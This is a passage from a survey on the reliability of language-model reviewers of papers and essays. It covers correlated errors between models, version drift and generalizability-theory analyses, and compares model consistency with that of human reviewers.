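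More generally, we can write a model's score as X = M + S + E, where M is the paper's merit, S is an error that all the models share, and E is an error peculiar to one model. If these are uncorrelated and equally variable in both models, the correlation between two models is

(Var(M) + Var(S)) / (Var(M) + Var(S) + Var(E))

Merit and shared error enter this formula in the same way, so a correlation of 0.8 could come from either one alone or from any mixture of the two.

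Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so researchers use an answer key to check how often models agree when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers would tempt anyone, so people would probably exceed 33 percent too. But models from the same company agreed on errors more than other pairs did, which the questions alone can't explain. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often.

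*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three possible reasons for such overlap: shared training text, similar training on human preferences, and similar architecture. It reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 when they forecast 568 events. These correlations probably overstate the overlap, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

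Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged pairs of chatbot responses in which one was known to be better. Each model picked the better response 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, while three independent judges with 92 percent accuracy would have reached about 98 percent.

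Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did. Their errors overlapped far less with those of small open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. But a panel of six leading and five small models was right 91.5 percent of the time, less often than the three leading models, so the small models' more independent errors did not make up for their lower accuracy.

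Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit for nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in about 0.02 percent of cases. Kohli estimates that groups of people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, but this comparison favours people because the answer key is the majority view of 100 people, so any mistake that most of them share counts as correct.

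### Similar reviews: shared accuracy or shared error?

There is no objective measure of a conference paper's merit, so researchers have measured how similar the reviews are. Baumann and colleagues turned each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors. A value of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

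| Reviews compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Reviews of different papers are highly similar partly because of stock phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached 1 percent. Such phrases also make reviews of the same paper look alike, so the 0.882 partly reflects style. In the actual ICLR 2026 reviews, the gap in similarity across papers was much smaller, with an average of 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the rest.

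*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares criticisms by human reviewers with criticisms by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. When the researchers paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another, about 21 percent of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3 percent of the pairs from two people.

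Part of that difference is due to length, because the AI reviews had at most five criticisms and the human ones averaged nearly nine. If two reviewers each make n points and share k of them, the matching rate is k/n². Reviewers who share a quarter of their points would have a matching rate of 6 percent if they made four points each and 3 percent if they made nine. Length could therefore explain a doubling, but not a sevenfold difference.

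Baumann and colleagues interpret the similarity as shared error. They argue that different people's mistakes partly cancel out when an editor combines their reviews, while similar models' mistakes add up. Their rewriting experiment showed that an author can also exploit a weakness that several models share. They also report that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82 percent of the time, and a higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. That comparison is biased towards people, since area chairs read the human scores before deciding and may discount reviews that look machine-written.

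Alternatively, competent reviewers may agree because the faults are real. The scientists in the *Nature* study judged 82 to 86 percent of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79 percent for the worst, so most of the points that the models share are probably correct. But the scientists also found recurring weaknesses that people did not have, such as unfamiliarity with the methods of a subfield and a habit of inflating minor issues, so the models evidently share some errors too.

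Agreement with a human criticism did little to predict whether an AI criticism was correct. AI criticisms that matched a human one were correct 84.4 percent of the time and the others 81.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing how often criticisms are correct when several models make them and when only one does would address the dispute more directly.

Even correct agreement reduces the variety of points that reviewers raise. In the *Nature* study, this loss came mainly from using several models. An AI reviewer repeated a human reviewer's points only slightly more often than another person did, so replacing one person with one model would barely reduce a panel's variety. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46 percent of the points that human reviewers made.

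Real reviews have also become more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a model to extract the separate problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of a paper rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Two reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

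Rewriting older human reviews with a language model, while keeping their content, raised the overlap by less than a percentage point, so style explains only a small part of that gap. However, the detector wrongly flagged 39.5 percent of human reviews that a model had only polished. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, possibly because the detector missed some AI use.

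The trend could reinforce itself if future models learn from these reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training on AI-written reviews made a model's ratings more concentrated and its reviews more alike, but cautions that more varied reviews are not necessarily better.

Models can find the same fault in a paper and still rate it differently. Guo describes an award-winning paper in which four models flagged the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

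### What to fix and report

A reliability figure for "Claude" or "Gemini" is of little use, because two versions released months apart can disagree on half the papers. The figure should be reported with the exact model identifier, the dates of the runs, the prompt, the temperature or reasoning effort, and the client software. The dates matter because some identifiers are aliases that a provider can point to a different model without notice. Changing only the client software changed Opus 4.6's accept share by 25 points. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the prompts, model versions and technical set-up of any AI tools they use in reviewing.

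Test-retest reliability requires both runs to use the same model version. To check this, *LLM Judges as Raters* rescored 12 fixed essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. The check caught one obvious change: the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, and the model stopped returning responses. Researchers should also save the original outputs, because a withdrawn model can't be rerun. If the model is open-weight, they can save the model itself.

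When a version changes, rescoring a fixed set of documents shows how far the scores have shifted. In the essay study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scores that checks first whether the new version still distinguishes between documents, then whether it changes their ranking more than an ordinary rerun would, and finally whether the average score has shifted.

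Correcting a model's average mark is easier than correcting its marks for individual essays. A correction based on 100 human-marked essays removed, on average, the apparent fall of 133 points between Sonnet versions, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95 percent of simulated cases. But across all the models, the typical distance between an essay's corrected mark and its human mark was still 160 points, down from 191 before correction. A cut-off such as "accept if the rating is 3 or more" needs a new comparison with current human decisions for every new version, as Guo recommends.

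## Separating the sources of error with generalizability theory

Most experiments on AI reviewers change one thing at a time, such as the run, the wording of the prompt or the model. In practice several of these can differ at once, and the true-score model combines their effects in a single error term, E. Generalizability theory, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, splits that term into parts. A researcher can use it to estimate how much each source of error contributes and predict which change to the procedure would reduce error most.

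### Objects, facets and designs

The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, meaning the things the scores should tell apart. At a conference these are the papers, and in a language exam they are usually the students, who may each write several essays.

The next step is to list the facets, or sources of error, such as the model, the prompt and the run. A facet can be random or fixed. If a conference considers several leading models equally acceptable, the model is a random facet, and the models in the study stand in for the others. If the conference has committed to one model, the facet is fixed, and that model's systematic tendencies count as part of the measurement instead of as error. The same data can therefore give different coefficients, depending on how broadly the conclusion is meant to apply.

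In a crossed design, every model scores every paper with every prompt. In a nested design, each paper has its own reviewers, as at most conferences. If three people give a paper low scores and review nothing else, nobody can tell whether they are harsh in general or disliked that paper. A crossed design separates these explanations. This is rarely practical with human reviewers, but a language model can easily read every paper.

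### The G-study

A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance comes from each source. In a design that crosses papers, models and prompts, a score is a sum of effects:

X = μ + p + m + q + pm + pq + mq + pmq + e

Here μ is the overall average, p is the paper's general standing, m is the model's severity and q is the prompt's severity. The term pm is the effect of a model on a particular paper's score, pq is the effect of a prompt on a particular paper's score, and mq is the extra severity of a model under one prompt. The term pmq is the effect specific to one combination of paper, model and prompt, and e is rerun noise. With a single run per combination, pmq and e cannot be separated and together form the residual.

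In an invented example, the variances are 0.40 for papers, 0.30 for paper-by-model, 0.15 for paper-by-prompt and 0.15 for the residual, which here is all rerun noise. The example leaves out severity for now because it doesn't affect how the papers rank. The variances add up to 1.00, so the correlation between two sets of scores equals the variance they share.

| What changes between the two sets of scores | Variance they share | Correlation |
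|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 | 0.85 |
| The prompt | 0.40 + 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The model | 0.40 + 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The model and the prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A researcher can calculate the variances from the correlations. Changing the prompt lowers the correlation from 0.85 to 0.70, so the paper-by-prompt variance is 0.15. Changing the model lowers it from 0.85 to 0.55, so the paper-by-model variance is 0.30. In practice, researchers apply the same logic using analysis of variance or a related method that fits all the scores at once.

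The rerun reliability of these scores is 0.85, but their generalizability over models and prompts is only 0.40. Zhu points out that a single judge under a single prompt has no variance component of its own, so a study with one model and one prompt could not detect the difference. In this example, such a study would estimate the variance between papers as 0.85, more than twice the correct figure.

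### The D-study

A decision study, or D-study, uses the components to predict the reliability of a procedure that nobody has tried yet. If each paper's score is an average over n_m models, n_q prompts and n_r runs of each combination, the error variance that affects the ranking is

σ²_δ = σ²_pm / n_m + σ²_pq / n_q + σ²_pmq / (n_m n_q) + σ²_e / (n_m n_q n_r)

and the relative coefficient, usually called the generalizability coefficient, is

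Eρ² = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_δ)

The table applies this to the invented example.

| Procedure | Reviews per paper | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, one run | 1 | 0.40 |
| One model, one prompt, ten runs | 10 | 0.46 |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 0.50 |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 0.57 |
| Three models crossed with three prompts | 9 | 0.71 |
| Nine models, each with its own prompt | 9 | 0.86 |

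Ten reruns cost more than any other procedure in the table and improve reliability the least, because they reduce only the rerun noise. Even an unlimited number of reruns would give a reliability of only 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47.

The last two rows use the same number of reviews, but the crossed procedure averages over only three models and three prompts, while the other averages over nine of each. So although a crossed design is better for estimating the components, it is often not the better choice for scoring papers once the components are known. However, reaching 0.86 requires nine suitable models and nine prompts that elicit the same judgement.

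With a single model, the coefficient can't exceed σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pm), which is 0.57 here, however many prompts and reruns are used. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a similar ceiling for benchmarks in which language models grade the answers of AI systems. In that study the object of measurement is the AI system, and adding questions doesn't remove the limit from having only one judge. When answers to MT-Bench questions were scored from 0 to 5, the ceiling for one judge was 0.600 if the judge could be any of the kinds represented in a panel of nine.

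Anand also tested the assumption behind these projections, that averaging k judges divides the variance from their particular reactions to each system by k. Across random groups of two and three judges, the observed variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted variance.

### Rankings and fixed cut-offs

Severity matters when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off, such as accepting every paper that scores 6 or more. The error variance then also includes the main effects of the model and the prompt:

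σ²_Δ = σ²_δ + σ²_m / n_m + σ²_q / n_q + σ²_mq / (n_m n_q)

The absolute coefficient, also called the index of dependability, is

Φ = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_Δ)

The absolute coefficient can never be higher than the relative coefficient. The two differ in the same way as an ICC for absolute agreement and an ICC for consistency, but they account for several sources of error.

The Brazilian essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* provide a real example. Each of the twelve models marked every essay three times with one set of instructions. The essay component in the table includes differences between essay topics.

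| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Model (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Model by essay | 3,716 | 15.4% |
| Rerun | 1,877 | 7.8% |

These components give a reliability of 0.91 for a typical model's reruns. For a single mark from an unspecified model, the relative coefficient is 0.72 and the absolute coefficient is 0.60. Averaging ten reruns of the same model would raise them to 0.79 and 0.65, while averaging one mark from each of three models would raise them to 0.89 and 0.82.

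The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and comparison runs at zero showed that this setting caused between 38 and 100 percent of the rerun variance, depending on the model. The analysis did not include the prompt as a facet, so any effect the prompt had on particular essays is mixed into the essay and model-by-essay components.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

If each additional score brings in new errors of every kind, the D-study reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula, used earlier in reverse to get from committees to single reviewers. For an average of k scores whose individual reliability is r,

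r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

In the invented example, nine models with their own prompts give 9 × 0.40 / (1 + 8 × 0.40), or 0.86, as before. The formula also shows how many scores a target requires:

k = R (1 − r) / (r (1 − R))

Raising reliability from r = 0.40 to R = 0.80 takes 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.40 × 0.20) = 6 combinations, each with a new model and a new prompt.

The formula works well for human reviewers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimated a reliability of 0.327 for a single ICLR 2025 reviewer and 0.663 for the average of a paper's reviewers. Putting 0.327 and their mean of 4.05 reviewers per paper into the formula also gives 0.663.

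If a reviewer has a rerun reliability of 0.85, the average of ten runs has a reliability of 10 × 0.85 / (1 + 9 × 0.85), or 0.98. This only means that another ten runs of the same model under the same prompt would give nearly the same averages. The generalizability of those averages over models and prompts is still 0.46.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

Suppose a paper deserves the score M, and run r of a model gives it

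X_r = M + B + E_r

where B is an error that recurs in every run and E_r is random. The average of k runs is M + B plus the average of the random errors. Its mean squared distance from M is

B² + σ²_E / k

Averaging k runs reduces only the random part of the error. If the model scores two points too low on average and its random errors have a standard deviation of one point, a single run typically misses by √5, or about 2.24 points, and the average of a hundred runs typically misses by about 2.00 points.

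The harshest model in the essay study was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over three runs, its marks were 189 points below the human marks on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the root-mean-square difference was 243 points. The constant shift therefore accounts for 189² / 243², or 60 percent, of the squared error. If Sonnet's reruns vary as much as the average model's, rerun noise accounts for about 1 percent. The rest is disagreement about particular essays, including errors in the human marks.

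A constant shift needs a correction to the scores or the cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adding back the average difference, estimated from 100 essays with human marks, reduced this to 10 percent. The correction also raised the share of essays that passed only on the model's marks from 1 to 16 percent, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't remove disagreement about individual essays.

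Huang and Zhou separated the two effects by rating 230 ICLR papers five times with GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that saw only titles and abstracts. Averaging five runs instead of using one raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.48. But Cohen's kappa for accept and reject decisions stayed at 0.046, because almost all the ratings were above the cut-off of 6. When they moved the cut-off so that the model rejected about as many papers as people did, kappa rose to 0.29, even with a single run.

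Averaging several models doesn't remove the errors they all share. A G-study counts those errors as variance between papers, which raises the generalizability coefficient. A panel like Kohli's, in which nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges, could therefore have a high coefficient and still make many of the same mistakes as a single model.

### The attenuation bound

Random error also limits how closely an AI reviewer's scores can match human ones. For two sets of scores, X and Y, with unrelated errors, rearranging the formula used earlier to compare two prompts gives

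r_XY = r_T × √(r_XX × r_YY)

where r_T is the correlation between the true scores. Since r_T can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, r_XX and r_YY. An AI reviewer with a rerun reliability of 0.85 could correlate at no more than √(0.85 × 0.327), or 0.53, with a single ICLR reviewer, and 0.75 with the average of a paper's reviewers.

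A check with human scores supports the formula. If a paper's reviewers are interchangeable, their true scores are the same and r_T is 1. One reviewer's score should then correlate with the average of the other reviewers' scores (about three) at √(0.327 × 0.60), or 0.44. Huang and Zhou found a rank correlation of 0.445.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) uses this bound to argue that a weak correlation between a model and expert reviewers need not mean that the model is inadequate, but the bound does not explain every weak correlation. GPT-4o-mini had a rerun reliability of 0.417 when it rated all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions, so the average of its three runs has a reliability of about 0.68. This puts the upper bound on its correlation with the human averages at about 0.67, but the observed correlation was 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by 0.67 gives a correlation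 of about 0.30 between the true scores, so random error explains only a small part of the model's disagreement with people.

The bound also implies that reruns can do little to improve a reviewer that is already consistent. Averaging k runs multiplies the correlation with any outside standard by √(k / (1 + (k − 1) r)), which never exceeds 1 / √r. With a rerun reliability r of 0.85, the correlation can rise by at most about 8 percent, for example from 0.40 to 0.43.

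The bound holds only if the errors are unrelated, so a model could exceed it if some human reviewers used a language model.

### Three applications

Three studies apply generalizability theory to automated scoring. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares human and AI markers of a Chinese exam. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines language models that grade other models. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) studies an older type of essay-scoring software.

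| Study | Object of measurement | Facets | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Student | Task, marker | Prompt wording, reruns, order |
| Messing | Average score on a set of items | Item, prompt wording, temperature, model, rerun | Order, version |
| Gui | Exam candidate | Task, text encoder, scoring method | Prompt wording, reruns, training seed, version |

**Chinese exam essays.** Song and colleagues had 30 students each write two stories and two email replies. Two trained people and seven models, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The table gives the variance components that affect how the students rank.

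| Component | People, stories | People, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student by marker | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

With two tasks of each type and two markers, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human markers and 0.71 for models. Part of the error in both figures comes from students who did better on one task than on another, which is not a fault in the marking. A measure closer to document review is how well two markers agree about the same texts when the task is treated as fixed. On that measure, human markers reached 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails, and models reached 0.54 and 0.65.

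The largest difference between people and models is in the residual, which is more than four times as large for the models. Each model scored each text only once, so rerun noise can't be separated from a model's consistent tendency to score a particular text unusually high or low. Running each model several times would close much of the gap if the residual is mostly rerun noise, but if it mostly reflects consistent tendencies, only adding more models would help.

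Adding more models did not always improve reliability either. For emails, a panel of one person and two models was less reliable than a panel of one person and one model, because a simple average gave two-thirds of the weight to the models, which were less reliable than the person.

**Grading AI answers for safety.** In Messing's main example, three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight reruns. The analysis measures the average safety score, not the safety of each response. Differences between the judging models accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of that average, and differences between responses within a hazard category accounted for 20.8 percent. Another 16.7 percent came from differences in how the models scored particular responses, and 12.4 percent from differences in how the wording affected each model's scores.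 Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5 percent, so it mattered almost entirely because it affected the models differently.

Messing reports standard errors instead of generalizability coefficients. Compared with one model and one wording, three models with three wordings would cut the standard error of the average by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight reruns would cut it by only about another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. Rerun noise was large for single responses but nearly cancelled out over 141 of them. The results are therefore a good guide for designing a benchmark, but they don't show that reruns are useless for a decision about one document.

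The usual standard error reflects only the number of items and can be badly misleading. Messing simulated studies of different sizes from 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers, each using one model and one wording. The usual 95 percent intervals worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all models and wordings only 78 percent of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of one arbitrary set-up.

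Gui's study covers 300 candidates who each wrote two texts for a Cambridge English exam. The scoring software uses an encoder to turn each text into numbers and a scoring method to turn those numbers into a mark. Gui combined six encoders with four scoring methods to make 24 versions. The largest variance components were 1.271 for the residual, 1.158 for candidates, 0.360 for candidate-by-task and 0.288 for candidate-by-scoring-method. Differences in severity accounted for almost none of the variance.

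When all 24 versions marked both texts, the relative coefficient was 0.773 and the absolute coefficient 0.763. With a single version, the absolute coefficient fell to 0.43. Trained scorers of this type normally give a text the same mark every time, so a rerun test would probably have shown near-perfect reliability. Adding versions beyond the 24 would not help much, because about half of the remaining error comes from having only two texts per candidate. Even with unlimited versions, the relative coefficient would be 1.158 / (1.158 + 0.180), or 0.87.

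Gui also checked whether reliability depends on the type of text. With each essay as the object of measurement, the absolute coefficient was 0.876 for the third of essays with the most predictable vocabulary and 0.838 for the least predictable third. The difference is small, with a 95 percent interval of 0.002 to 0.080. But within the set of 24 versions, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 took 12 versions for the first group and 16 for the second. The average distance from the examiners' marks was nearly the same for both groups, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

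A test on the following year's exam shows why both coefficients are needed. The relative coefficient was almost unchanged at 0.769, but the absolute coefficient fell to 0.533. The software's marks had shifted by an average of 1.64 points on a 15-point scale, and the size of the shift differed between scoring methods. The software still ranked candidates about as consistently as before, but pass/fail decisions based on a fixed mark would have been much less dependable.

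### Few models and unrepresentative ones

A G-study of AI reviewers often includes hundreds of documents but only a handful of models. With three models, the estimate of the variance in severity uses only two independent differences between models. If severity is normally distributed and other errors are negligible, the 95 percent interval for that variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. With 12 models, the interval runs from half the estimate to about three times it. Adding documents hardly narrows either interval.

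These intervals also assume that the models tested are a random sample of the models the conclusion covers, which is rarely true. Four of the seven models in the Chinese exam study came from OpenAI. Messing treats models as a fixed facet because people choose a judging model on purpose. This is reasonable for someone who will keep using the same models, but it provides no evidence about other models.

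The choice of models can greatly change the result. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another model accessed through a different provider. Without those three, the ceiling for a single judge on MT-Bench rose from 0.600 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 fell from 25 to 5. Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undetermined unless researchers report which judges it covers.

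The same applies to prompts. In another of Messing's examples, a multiple-choice test with four wordings of the instructions, wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70 percent. Messing had a sound reason to exclude it, since it didn't ask for the same kind of answer, but a statement such as "wording hardly matters" applies only to the wordings that the researcher considered acceptable.

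Model versions are even harder to sample. A researcher can include past versions as a facet, but can't randomly sample versions that don't exist yet.

### Unstable and negative estimates

The variance of the object of measurement can also be hard to estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to the safety scores of five AI models on four benchmarks, with four set-ups of the software around the models. The models are the object of measurement, so their variance has to be estimated from only five of them. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The paper rightly concludes that the data are not enough to tell whether the scores are useless or very good.

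Estimated variances can even be negative, although a true variance never is. Suppose two models each score four papers once.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Model B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

In an analysis of variance, the estimate for papers is

σ²_p = (MS_p − MS_res) / n_m

where MS_p is the mean square for papers, which reflects differences between their average scores, and MS_res is the mean square for what remains after removing the averages of papers and models. Every paper here averages 6, so MS_p is 0. MS_res is 1.33, and the estimate is −0.67. The likely explanation is that the true variance is small and chance pushed the estimate below zero.

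Researchers usually replace negative variance estimates with zero, as Song and colleagues and Gui did. This can bias the results because it removes errors in one direction only. If the negative component is a source of error, setting it to zero makes the estimated error larger than the original numbers imply. Anand therefore uses zero when reporting shares of variance but keeps the negative values when calculating the total error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead uses Bayesian estimation, which shows the uncertainty in each coefficient as a range of plausible values. With very few models, that range depends heavily on the analysis's assumptions.

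A technical fault can also hide a variance component. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models at first returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8 percent of the reruns. The rerun variance therefore appeared to be zero, as if every model were perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the problem from the identification numbers attached to the responses, so anyone running a G-study should record these numbers.

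## Models and people compared on research papers

Many claims that AI reviewers are more consistent than people are based on comparing a model's agreement with itself across runs to the agreement between two different people. A few studies of research papers make a fairer comparison, and only some of them still find that the model is more consistent.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose that people and models are equally consistent, and that for both, 30 percent of the variance in scores comes from quality that all reviewers recognise, 50 percent from each reviewer's lasting opinion of particular papers, and 20 percent from chance.

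| Comparison | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer repeated, for both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two different reviewers, for both | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two panels of three different reviewers, for both | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One model repeated, two different people | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Two panels of three models, two single people | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The first three comparisons correctly show no difference. The last two show a large difference caused entirely by their design. In the fourth row, the model's lasting opinions count as reliability, while the people's count as error. In the fifth, averaging partly cancels the models' errors but not the people's.

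In a fair comparison, the same things should change between the two measurements for models as for people, and each score should average the same number of judgements. The papers, scale and reliability coefficient should also match, since they all affect the result.

Reruns like the Auckland group's have no fair human counterpart yet, because the NeurIPS experiments didn't measure people's test-retest reliability.

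Comparing one model's consistency with that of a changing group of human reviewers is unfair, but it may reflect the choice a conference organiser faces. Having one model read every submission would make decisions more repeatable because there would be a single judge. One editor who decided on every paper would bring much the same gain, but most people would see that a paper the editor happened to dislike would have no second chance.

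### The APRES experiment

Zhao and colleagues base their claim about consistency on an experiment modelled on the two at NeurIPS. It used OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model first reviewed each test paper using a rubric of more than 60 items, which an automated search had tuned to predict citations. A judge model then read two papers at a time, together with their reviews, and picked the better one. Glicko-2, a rating system developed for chess, turned the results of up to 20,000 comparisons into a rating for each paper, and the top 25 percent counted as accepted.

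Zhao and colleagues calculated how often each pair of models disagreed about acceptance, and how often each model disagreed with its own rerun. They compared these rates with the 25.9 and 23 percent disagreement between human committees. Disagreement was low between a model and its rerun, and between models from the same company. Many pairs of models from different companies disagreed less than the human committees, but some did worse than a random baseline.

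At an acceptance rate of 25 percent, random selection produces 37.5 percent disagreement, so the top quarters chosen by a pair of models at that level would overlap no more than expected by chance. The same appendix also reports a strong relationship between the models' ratings and the conferences' actual decisions. That relationship is unlikely to hold for both models in such a pair, because if both had favoured the papers that the conferences accepted, their selections should have overlapped more than chance.

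Only the pairs of models from different companies resemble two independent committees. Rerunning a model is like having the same committee meet twice, and two models from one company are more like colleagues who trained together.

Even the cross-company pairs had an advantage over the NeurIPS committees, because their ratings pool more judgements. The test set was a tenth of 26,707 papers, so 20,000 comparisons give each paper about 15, while a NeurIPS decision typically rested on three or four reviews. If human reviewers had a reliability of 0.30 each, the Spearman-Brown formula would give the average of four a reliability of 0.63 and the average of fifteen 0.87. If scores are also normally distributed and a quarter of papers are accepted, two panels of four would disagree on about 22 percent of papers and two panels of fifteen on about 13 percent. Fifteen comparisons probably carry less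 information than 15 reviews, because picking the better of two papers conveys less than a full review score. Still, pooling alone could make the cross-company pairs agree more often than the NeurIPS committees.

A model, not the conferences' human reviewers, wrote the reviews that accompanied the papers, so the judges did not agree merely because they had read the same human opinions. But Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether each judge had its own set of reviews, or whether a rerun started from new ones. If the reviews stayed the same, the experiment resembles several area chairs deciding from one set of reviews, whereas NeurIPS gave each committee its own reviewers. Guo's reruns suggest that reusing reviews could hide a lot of variation, at least for Gemini models.

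All the models also worked from the same long rubric. This is a sensible way to make reviewing more consistent, and it might work for people too, but the NeurIPS committees had no comparable rubric. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using models from those of the rubric and pooling. The evidence supports only the conclusion that this pipeline gives repeatable results when the model stays the same, or at least comes from the same maker.

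### People and a model judging twice

Studies rarely retest people on research papers, but *From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026) did. Its annotators read 50 papers and divided each paper's contribution among its main sections, for instance by giving the method section more weight than the introduction. The annotators later repeated the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did it twice.

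| Agreement between rounds | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.891 | 0.952 |
| 95% interval | 0.856–0.922 | 0.927–0.970 |
| Share of weight that moved between sections | 13% | 6% |
| Same section ranked first | 74% | 92% |

The third row is half the total difference between the two sets of weights. The model was more consistent on every measure in the table, and this time the comparison is appropriate because it compares each reviewer with itself.

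This task is very different from reviewing, though. The correlation measures how similar the rankings of a paper's sections were in the two rounds, and nobody had to decide whether one paper was better than another. The correlation for people was far above any of the usual estimates of agreement between peer reviewers, but those estimates compare different people judging merit. The gap may reflect the easier task as much as the fact that each person was compared with themselves.

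Some of the model's consistency may also come from relying on section length. A formula based mainly on the length of each section had a rank correlation of 0.760 with Claude's weights and less than 0.669 with the human ones. Section length is the same in every run, so a reviewer that relied on it heavily would be very consistent. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce the same bias each time, and they don't treat the model's higher consistency as evidence of accuracy.

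The number of responses averaged per query could reverse the result. According to the appendix, all experiments averaged five responses per query, but this appears in connection with smaller models that ran locally, so it may not apply to Claude. If it does, each of Claude's rounds is an average of five answers, while each human round is a single attempt. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.952 between averages of five implies about 0.80 between single answers, which is below the human figure. This calculation is rough because the formula isn't designed for rank correlations within papers.

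Memory works in the other direction, since annotators who remembered their first weights would look steadier than they are.

Human evaluators were more consistent than language models in a test on Chinese papers in philosophy, sociology, education and psychology. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.6 each scored 120 manuscripts twice under a broad prompt, and all three had an ICC below 0.75 between rounds. The human evaluators' consistency was in the range usually called good, which starts at 0.75.

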